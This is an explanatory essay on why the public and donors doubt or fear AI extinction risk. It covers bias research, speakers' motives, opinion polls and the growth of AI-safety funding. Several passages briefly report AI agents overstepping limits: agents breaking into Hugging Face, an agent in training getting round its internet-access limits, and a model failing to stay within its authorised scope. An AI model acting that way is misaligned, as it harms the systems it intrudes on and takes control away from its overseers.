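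Thornley shows that the view has implausible implications, but so does the alternative. If creating happy people is good in the same way as saving them, a couple who stop at three children when they could raise a happy fourth have passed up a benefit comparable to saving a life. Many sceptics will find that harder to believe than anything in his dilemmas.

A donor can also care about humanity's survival without claiming to speak for the unborn. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. People want their grandchildren to have children and somebody to continue their science, religion or football club. These are interests of living people, who can state and debate them.

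If the danger is as near as some advocates believe, living people can also say what they want done about it. More than four-fifths of the people who will be alive in 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends, are alive today. About a quarter of the world's population are children, but governments could ask everyone else, through elections or through citizens' assemblies that hear from both sides. That would give a programme authority that private donors lack, but it would also oblige advocates to accept an answer they did not like. If voters heard the case and preferred to spend the money on malaria nets, advocates who had consulted them because the danger was near could hardly overrule them by appealing to 10 trillion future people.

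## How far do bias and self-interest explain the doubt and the alarm?

If voters heard the case for AI-risk funding and chose to fund malaria nets instead, some advocates would suspect that the voters had failed to grasp how bad extinction would be. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay on cognitive biases that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the size of a disaster, so the largest disasters get too little attention. Sceptics similarly attribute the advocates' alarm to science fiction, a close-knit community that admires worry, or AI companies that profit from looking powerful. Both sides can cite evidence, but much of it concerns how strongly people feel about a catastrophe rather than how probable it is.

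### Birds and starving children

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a survey about birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, who reported it in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), asked 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much more their households would pay in higher prices to cover the ponds with nets. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. About 70 per cent gave usable answers. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in each group. The average was only a tenth higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, a difference that could easily be chance.

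Exxon paid for the research because it expected the government to use similar surveys to claim damages for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. The researchers say that Exxon did not influence their choice of experiments, and Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass the test. The wording of the questionnaires matters more than Exxon's funding. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that they also gave the birds as a share of the local population (much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent). A respondent who looked at the share rather than the number would have seen three small problems of similar size.

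Other surveys have given mixed results. The economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 comparable tests in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, and in most of them people offered more money for a larger benefit. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) describes a survey in which people asked about a larger set of species offered more than a separate group asked about a smaller set, but people asked about both sets did not offer more for the larger one. Together, these results suggest that people respond to scale, though often much less than proportionally. This habit would give a donor no reason to think extinction improbable. She could accept everything the advocates say about probability and still offer little more to save 800,000 expected lives than to save 8,000.

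A second line of research concerns sympathy for individuals. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People who saw a photograph of one needy girl and read about her gave $2.83 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. Participants who first read a short lesson about this tendency gave an average of $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 after reading the statistics, so the lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing gifts to the girl.

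The result has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records that Maier and colleagues found no such effect in 2024. Their roughly 1,000 participants said what they would give but handed over no money. Identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3 per cent of the variation in their answers. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists that attempt as a failure too, because people were no more willing to help one identified victim than one unidentified one.

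Real gifts may differ from imaginary ones, so the original finding could still be right. But it would do little to explain why donors prefer bed nets to AI safety, because nobody knows which children the nets will save.

### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the larger gap between the first two, but he saw it between the last two, because only extinction ends humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order from best to worst, as most did, then said which gap was greater.

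Some participants read only the outcomes. Others also read a reminder that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, or a promise that this future would be free of war, crime and sadness. The table shows how many judged the gap between 80 and 100 per cent to be the larger one.

| Participants | Bare outcomes | Reminder of the long term | Promise of a very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
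| British public (1,251) | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public (855) | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | not asked | 77% |
| People who call existential risk the most important cause (71) | 86% | not asked | 95% |

When the victims were zebras, 44 per cent of the British participants and 35 per cent of the Americans thought extinction was by far the worse outcome. Schubert and colleagues conclude that thinking about so many human deaths draws attention away from the future, and that many people forget the long term until someone mentions it. The jump from 23 to 50 per cent supports this. But the reminder included only the advocates' argument, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

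The majority's answer is not obviously a mistake. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so for someone who counts only living people, the first gap is four times as large as the second. Many participants changed their answers when told the future would be happy, but this was new information. In an earlier part of the study, participants had expected the future to be only about as good as the present. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to side with Parfit, perhaps because reflection favours his view or because such people differ in other ways.

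Participants in this study did not have to estimate how probable extinction was. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates. Its surveys covered extinction from any cause, with AI as one example, and date from 2022 to 2024, before the incidents that made AI risk front-page news. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

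A 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so these people were not giving it a low rank because they thought it nearly impossible. Asked how probable extinction would have to be to come first, the median American said 30 per cent. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in two experiments:

- About half of 1,000 Americans first considered a threat to a city of one million. This lowered the median probability at which they would put extinction first from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave it no higher priority against other problems.
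- In a group of 568, some took a 10 to 15 minute lesson in expected value. Their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, against 12 per cent among those who had no lesson, and their priorities were the same.

If poor arithmetic were the main obstacle, the lesson should have helped. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about present suffering, or may doubt that anyone can find measures that work. Both are ordinary objections to the funding, which an advocate has to answer rather than attribute to bias. Scope neglect also cannot explain the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction by AI, because they were asked how probable it is.

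### What makes a catastrophe easy to believe

Some biases raise people's estimates of probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave a typical estimate of 0.14 per cent for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another gave a typical estimate of 0.47 per cent for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second event includes the first, so it cannot be more probable. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to picture.

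A scenario such as *AI 2027* gives reasons of this kind throughout. A reader may finish it thinking extinction more likely than before, although each added detail makes that exact story less likely. The effect is not inevitable, since Field detected no change of opinion when AI experts read a passage by an advocate, but that passage was short, and a longer story may affect readers differently.

Fiction may also contribute to the alarm. The essay in *Prospect* traces the idea of rebellious creations from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), a play in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to the *Terminator* films. If people judge how probable something is by how easily they can imagine it, a century of such stories will have raised their estimates of the danger from AI.

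Familiar fiction can also make a real danger sound silly. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, and a reader who dismissed them as mere fiction would have been wrong. Schubert and colleagues mention research on the opposite bias, in which people neglect new kinds of disaster because they remember no examples. Nobody has measured whether the films or the lack of precedents influences beliefs about AI more.

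Communities can also reward concern. A commentator at Talking Points Memo describes current and former employees of AI companies swapping estimates of the chance of near-term extinction. One man says under 10 per cent, another over 10 and a bolder one over 50. The commentator compares this to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory and to venture capital, where investors back many wild plans because one might succeed. People in such a group may take a high estimate as a sign of seriousness and think that someone who says 0.1 per cent has not understood the issue.

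The belief can also flatter the people who hold it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that colleagues there talked of "crunch time" and the "endgame", and believed they had to build the technology because nobody else would do so responsibly (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). People who think this way have a reason to regard their jobs as among the most important in history, so they would find it unpleasant to conclude that the danger was small, even if no money depended on it.

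The same commentator also noticed left-leaning opponents of the industry immediately dismissing Coxon's warning as an attempt to scare people, and thought this response fit their existing assumptions too well.

### Does fear sell AI?

That reply reflects a suspicion that AI companies promote their technology by warning how powerful it is. A machine that might kill everyone must be extremely capable, so the warning impresses investors and customers. It also makes the companies' own staff look like the only people qualified to discuss the subject. The Prospect essay argues that "boosters" and "doomers" are more alike than they appear, because both proclaim how awesome the technology is. In the essay, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complains that journalists treat insiders with awe and put critics in a "sceptics box". Some critics see the talk of extinction mainly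 as a distraction from present harms.

Doomsday arguments may also help AI companies recruit. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, and says they tempt the leading companies because they help attract a certain kind of employee. His criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry because he advises OpenAI.

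Coxon says that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private and soften their language for the press. This suggests that the warnings are not only advertising. If they were, executives would be calmer in private than in public, and companies would drop the warnings when they began to hurt business. Coxon is only one witness, but Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one, which would be an unlikely thing to advertise.

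Employees' sincerity does not refute the whole charge, however. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. The Baptists thought drinking immoral, and the bootleggers sold more when the shops were shut. An AI company can profit from its employees' honest fears in the same way, for instance if they lead to rules that only a large company can afford to follow. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, which such rules would hurt.

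### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic helping to train new models. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He left without any and said he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares.

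He did keep his shares in OpenAI. If talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, he may still profit from it, although accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be a reckless way to raise the value of his shares. The post also made him famous, with over 115 million views by the next day. On balance, the sacrifice makes it hard to believe he was marketing anything for Anthropic.

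This doesn't settle whether Coxon is right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but was worried about what competition would lead it to do. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. When people asked how AI would kill everyone, he wrote that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of reckless thinking inside the two companies plausible. Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe and how they behave, but he and they can offer only informed opinions about the future.

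Marcus adds that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Someone who trains language models may be well placed to judge whether the models will escape control, but whether an escaped system could start a nuclear war depends on how armies guard their weapons. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. They warned that this could change if armed forces gave AI models a part in the decision to use them.

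Other employees have taken similar risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their shares, but he could not have counted on that. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. Six of them signed anonymously, so they risked less and their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity.

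Warnings can also work against a company's commercial interests. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

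Holding back a product can be good publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics called this a stunt, and the company released the model nine months later without any obvious disaster. The pauses of 2026 are hard to explain as pure advertising, because they followed failures that outsiders had seen and were probably more expensive, since rivals could use the time to catch up. They show that OpenAI took a demonstrated loss of control seriously, but it also had legal and commercial reasons to do so, and it need not have believed that AI would end civilisation.

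### When a motive is a reason for doubt

Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to found a company built on a different approach from today's language models, so he gains if investors consider those models a dead end. Guerrero-Saade's employer sells protection against ordinary cyberattacks. Bender has co-written a book, *The AI Con*, just as Yudkowsky and Soares have written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave almost nobody to listen to.

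The writer C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of explaining how an opponent came to be wrong before showing that he is wrong. Suppose a man works through his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. Lewis pointed out that studying the man's psychology cannot show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to check the calculation, and it is worth asking what led him astray only if the sum is wrong. Likewise, an argument for AI risk is equally good or bad whether it comes from a company's founder or from someone with nothing to gain.

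Lewis's advice works less well when nobody can do the sum. Much of the case for AI risk reaches the public as testimony from informed people that the danger is real, so their motives matter. A warning's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. The table uses invented figures for a listener who initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
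|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with nothing at stake | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Specialist who gains by warning | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Specialist who loses by warning | 30% | 5% | 6 | 5.7% |
| Sincere person who knows no more than the listener | 30% | 30% | 1 | 1% |

A warning from a specialist who gains by giving it barely changes the listener's mind, because she would probably have given it even if the danger were small. But her interest does not lower the probability of danger below 1 per cent. A sceptic who shows that a company profits from fear has a reason to ignore its warnings, but needs another reason to think the danger is small. Likewise, an advocate who shows that LeCun profits from calm still needs another reason to think the danger is large.

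Even warnings that require personal sacrifice can mislead, because the public hears only from the people who give them. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of resigning in alarm this year if the danger is imaginary. The chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. If a real danger made each resignation ten times as probable, at least one would be almost certain. News that somebody has resigned is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real than if it is imaginary, whereas the resignation of a particular researcher chosen in advance would be 10 times as likely. A wave of resignations would be much more informative, provided the people leaving had not persuaded one another.

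A speaker's motives matter less when listeners can check the claim. METR, an outside group, investigated what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, which made the company's reasons for talking about the incident largely irrelevant. No investigator can check a claim that AI will kill everyone by 2036, so anyone who takes it on trust has to consider what the person making it stands to gain.

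## How does the distrust show in support for AI-risk funding?

Despite distrust of doomsday scenarios, most people polled in six countries see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon left Anthropic. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in each of the six countries chose one of those three answers.

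These answers measure worry, which is a poor guide to support for funding. Someone who worries about AI may oppose regulating it, and someone who wants regulation may not want to pay for safety research. Pollsters have often asked about worry and regulation, but rarely about funding.

### What people worry about

A third of Americans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, according to an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. Extinction came last among the dangers described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. Forty per cent of Democrats saw a high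 risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans.

The two polls agree fairly well, since 37 per cent of Public First's American respondents chose "almost certainly" or "significant". But neither gives a probability, and one person's moderate risk may be 1 per cent and another's 30. The public's numerical estimates also change enormously with the wording of the question. It is hard to believe that one American adult in six really expects AI to destroy humanity and carries on much as before, so some probably chose the strongest answer to show alarm.

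### Support for slowing AI down

Most Americans want more control over AI, but the share depends on the alternative the question offers. The table compares two polls from 2025 with three from autumn 2026. Gallup carried out the first, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned the second. The third is by the progressive firm Data for Progress, and Common Dreams describes it in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The last is an Associated Press-NORC poll, which Boston 25 News reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

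| Poll | Americans questioned | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agree |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Do not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% agree |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules, and ban superintelligence for good | 68% support, 25% oppose |
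| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause development because of the risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Data for Progress and Public First asked about a pause within about a week of each other and found 68 and 48 per cent support, respectively. Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which combined a pause with a new regulator and a permanent ban. Public First made people choose between a pause and the benefits of more powerful AI. Advocates and opponents can each cite a real poll, but the lower figure is a better guide to support once someone argues against a pause.

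CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes another poll, which surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most favoured slowing AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which it can do while slowing down only if China slows down too.

### What would voters pay?

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave that rating to protecting workers, and most gave it to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Respondents could call every goal very important without giving anything up.

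The Gallup question did include a trade-off, slower development, and 80 per cent accepted it. But many people have no particular wish for faster AI, so they would give up little by accepting. Paying taxes is a different trade-off. If the American government spent $1 billion a year on AI safety research, each adult's share would be about $4. Pollsters could ask whether people would pay that, and whether they would rather spend it on hospitals, but none did in the 2025 and 2026 polls described here.

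The closest evidence comes from Coleman and colleagues, whose American sample ranked extinction sixth of eight problems, but those surveys ended in 2024. The incidents of 2026 may have moved extinction up the list, but polls that let respondents give every problem the top rating don't show that.

### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

Americans were becoming more worried about AI well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March, in which 55 per cent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points, to 70 per cent. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37 per cent in March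 2025 to 43 per cent that June.

In October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans told ABC pollsters that AI was bad for society, about the same as Quinnipiac's 55 per cent in March. Support for restricting superintelligence was also similar, at 64 per cent in autumn 2025 and 68 per cent in September 2026. The questions in each pair differ too much to measure the effect of the incidents, but a dramatic change in opinion would probably still have shown up. Data for Progress published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so most of its interviews must have taken place before his warning, though after the break-in.

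AI researchers gave similar answers in a small survey by the technology news site Cybernews. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow it, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the present pace.

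Cybernews questioned only 103 people, online, from 1 to 9 October. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The AI Impacts survey behind the 10 per cent median in an earlier section covered 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but it dates from December 2024.

Support for slowing down did not depend on expecting machines to take over. When Cybernews asked researchers about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use by people, 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as economic disruption and concentrated power, and fewer chose AI systems with goals of their own. However, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 63.7 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity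 within five years. Many researchers evidently take that danger seriously but expect human misuse to do harm first.

### Who pays for work on AI risk

Private donors supply most of the identifiable grant money, and one organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), directs more than half of it. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

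The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures for its row. Figures for the other funders come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose compiler says it often relies on best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and building the field; biosecurity is separate |
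| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m | About $350m (estimate) | Its own funds and other donors' gifts that it recommends |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | About $250m (estimate) | Its AI safety grants only |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m planned | Misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $20–40m planned | Grants financed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, mostly for AI existential risk |

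Including some smaller funders, the bulletin's estimates total about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, since one funder may give to another. The bulletin also estimates Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $400 million, compared with the organisation's own figure of $351 million. The bulletin adds up published grants from two of the organisation's funds, while Coefficient Giving counts by type of work. The totals are small beside all American charitable giving, which was about $590 billion in 2024, but they have grown fast, with the 2026 estimate more than three times the 2025 one.

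The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, could in principle outspend all the other funders. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that values the foundation's assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that is a stake in OpenAI rather than cash. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, almost all of it to community organisations. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as a private foundation.

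The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since risen sharply. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Much of this has nothing to do with extinction. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* lists $100 million for using AI against Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on the economy, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local non-profits. The programme closest to AI risk, which the foundation calls resilience, began in June with just over $130 million, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). That programme also covers AI's effects on children, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models, so counting the whole $1 billion as AI-risk funding would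 overstate it several times over.

Governments spend much less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says its budget is about £66 million a year. It also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund with more than £27 million from public and private backers, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* explains. Coefficient Giving recently approved a single grant of $160 million, nearly five times the size of that fund, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart in 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its own.

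Birnbaum reports that opponents of strict AI regulation, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 American elections to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light rules. Leading the Future, the main political group the two men support, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Political donations can influence the law without changing anyone's view of extinction risk, so weak regulation is not good evidence that voters distrust the warnings.

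Private funding depends even less on public opinion. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn can give their money away without anyone else's agreement, so they could keep funding research to prevent doomsday scenarios even if most people found those scenarios absurd. A government that wanted to fund the same research would have to persuade voters, or at least avoid annoying them.

### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

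Coefficient Giving might not fund this work at all if Holden Karnofsky had not changed his mind. In May 2012, when he was running GiveWell, he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on the online forum LessWrong, explaining at length why he would not recommend giving the institute money. The institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was then the best-known group working on AI risk.

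Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's reasoning. The institute hoped to specify a goal so carefully that a powerful AI could safely pursue it. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a machine would be extremely dangerous even if every expert approved the design, because they could have missed something. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would act on its own conclusions. He expected people to build powerful tools first and use them to make later systems safer. Finally, he thought the institute's scenario depended on more assumptions than its supporters noticed. Pinker later made a similar complaint about chains of hypotheticals.

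Karnofsky was just as critical of the institute as an organisation. He saw few achievements, few endorsements from impressive outsiders, and little effort to test its ideas where they could fail, yet its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance that the institute was right would justify a donation. He concluded that withholding funds would probably serve its mission better than giving more, given how much money it already had. Still, he called existential risk a fairly promising field for donors and said he would look into it further.

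Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, accepted many of the criticisms of its management. Yudkowsky disputed the distinction between tools and agents, arguing among other things that people could not check a very capable tool's plans well enough to use them safely. Muehlhauser later went to work for Karnofsky, and Coefficient Giving still lists him among the leaders of its AI work.

By 2015 Karnofsky was helping to build Open Philanthropy, which made its first grants on AI risk that year. In 2016 he made the subject one of its priorities. He estimated that there was at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He also thought that few other donors were paying attention and that more money could help researchers enter the field.

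In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had long wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that AI researchers had good reasons to dismiss the danger but weren't bothering to explain them, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. Then he got to know people in the field, watched how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers discussed safety. He concluded that the experts had no unstated rebuttal, and that most of them had never studied the question closely because no academic field had taken responsibility for it.

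This is a good reason to change one's mind. Silence about an argument is weak evidence against it unless the people who are silent have examined it. But this reason would not have moved him far without some independent grounds for thinking the danger real. His objection about tools is weaker now, because AI companies compete to sell agents and the systems that broke into Hugging Face were agents. His doubts about the chain of assumptions remain unresolved.

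A sceptic can still wonder how much Karnofsky's friends influenced him. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which the Amodeis co-founded, in 2025. These friendships make his change of mind weaker evidence for everyone else, for the reason Carlsmith gave when he admitted that his own circle was heavily selected. They do not prove that Karnofsky was right in 2012 and wrong in 2016, because people who spend years on a subject tend to befriend others who work on it.

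### Why do donors give, or refuse?

Surveys of donors provide much less information about reasons than Karnofsky did. Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, who are more likely than most donors to have considered giving to AI safety. In its 2019 survey of about 2,500 people, global poverty was the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose one broad area, about 41 per cent chose the long-term future and existential risk, more than chose any other. About four in ten had changed their main cause since joining the movement, and more than half of those had moved towards the long-term future.

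These figures show that donors can change their minds in a community where many people they meet argue for it. They do not show why anyone refused. A member who ranked global poverty first may have distrusted the forecasts, doubted that AI-risk work would help, or felt more strongly about children dying now. Jeff Kaufman gave a clear reason in 2018, when he wrote that the work lacked feedback, but he is only one donor.

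Coefficient Giving says it is giving more partly because many experts now expect powerful AI sooner than they did. The head of its AI grantmaking does too, largely because of rapid progress in AI, the spread of AI agents that write code, and the growth of AI companies' revenue. Coefficient Giving also wants grantees to expand now because they may soon receive a wave of new donations. It has over $1 billion to commit, but its main constraint is the staff time needed to investigate grants, and its staff still expect to reject many good proposals. Distrust therefore cannot be the only thing limiting spending.

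No study isolates distrust as the cause of low funding. Polls measure worry and preferences, and funding totals reflect the choices of a few wealthy donors. The experiments by Coleman and colleagues came closest, but they tested poor arithmetic as the cause, not distrust, and participants weren't deciding how to spend real money. A better experiment would give people, say, $20 to divide between an AI-safety charity and malaria nets. Some would first read about failed predictions of doom, others about the difficulty of measuring results, and a control group about neither. If the first group gave less to AI safety than the control group but the second did not, that would show a measurable effect of distrust in forecasts.

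### Does talk of doom take money from present harms?

Some critics think AI risk already receives too much attention. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and argued that societies should deal with biased decisions, lost jobs and the abuse of facial recognition. This criticism was still common in late 2026. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that sceptics say doomsday scenarios distract people from immediate harm and could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. It also quotes LeCun, who considers central control of AI the greatest danger because AI will filter all the information people receive.

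Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. According to this argument, it does so by bringing hype and investment to AI, letting technology executives dominate discussion while they call for self-regulation, allowing companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues find no sign that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, and they point out that extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. They also note that academics and campaigners signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. The executives may still have had more influence than the other signatories.

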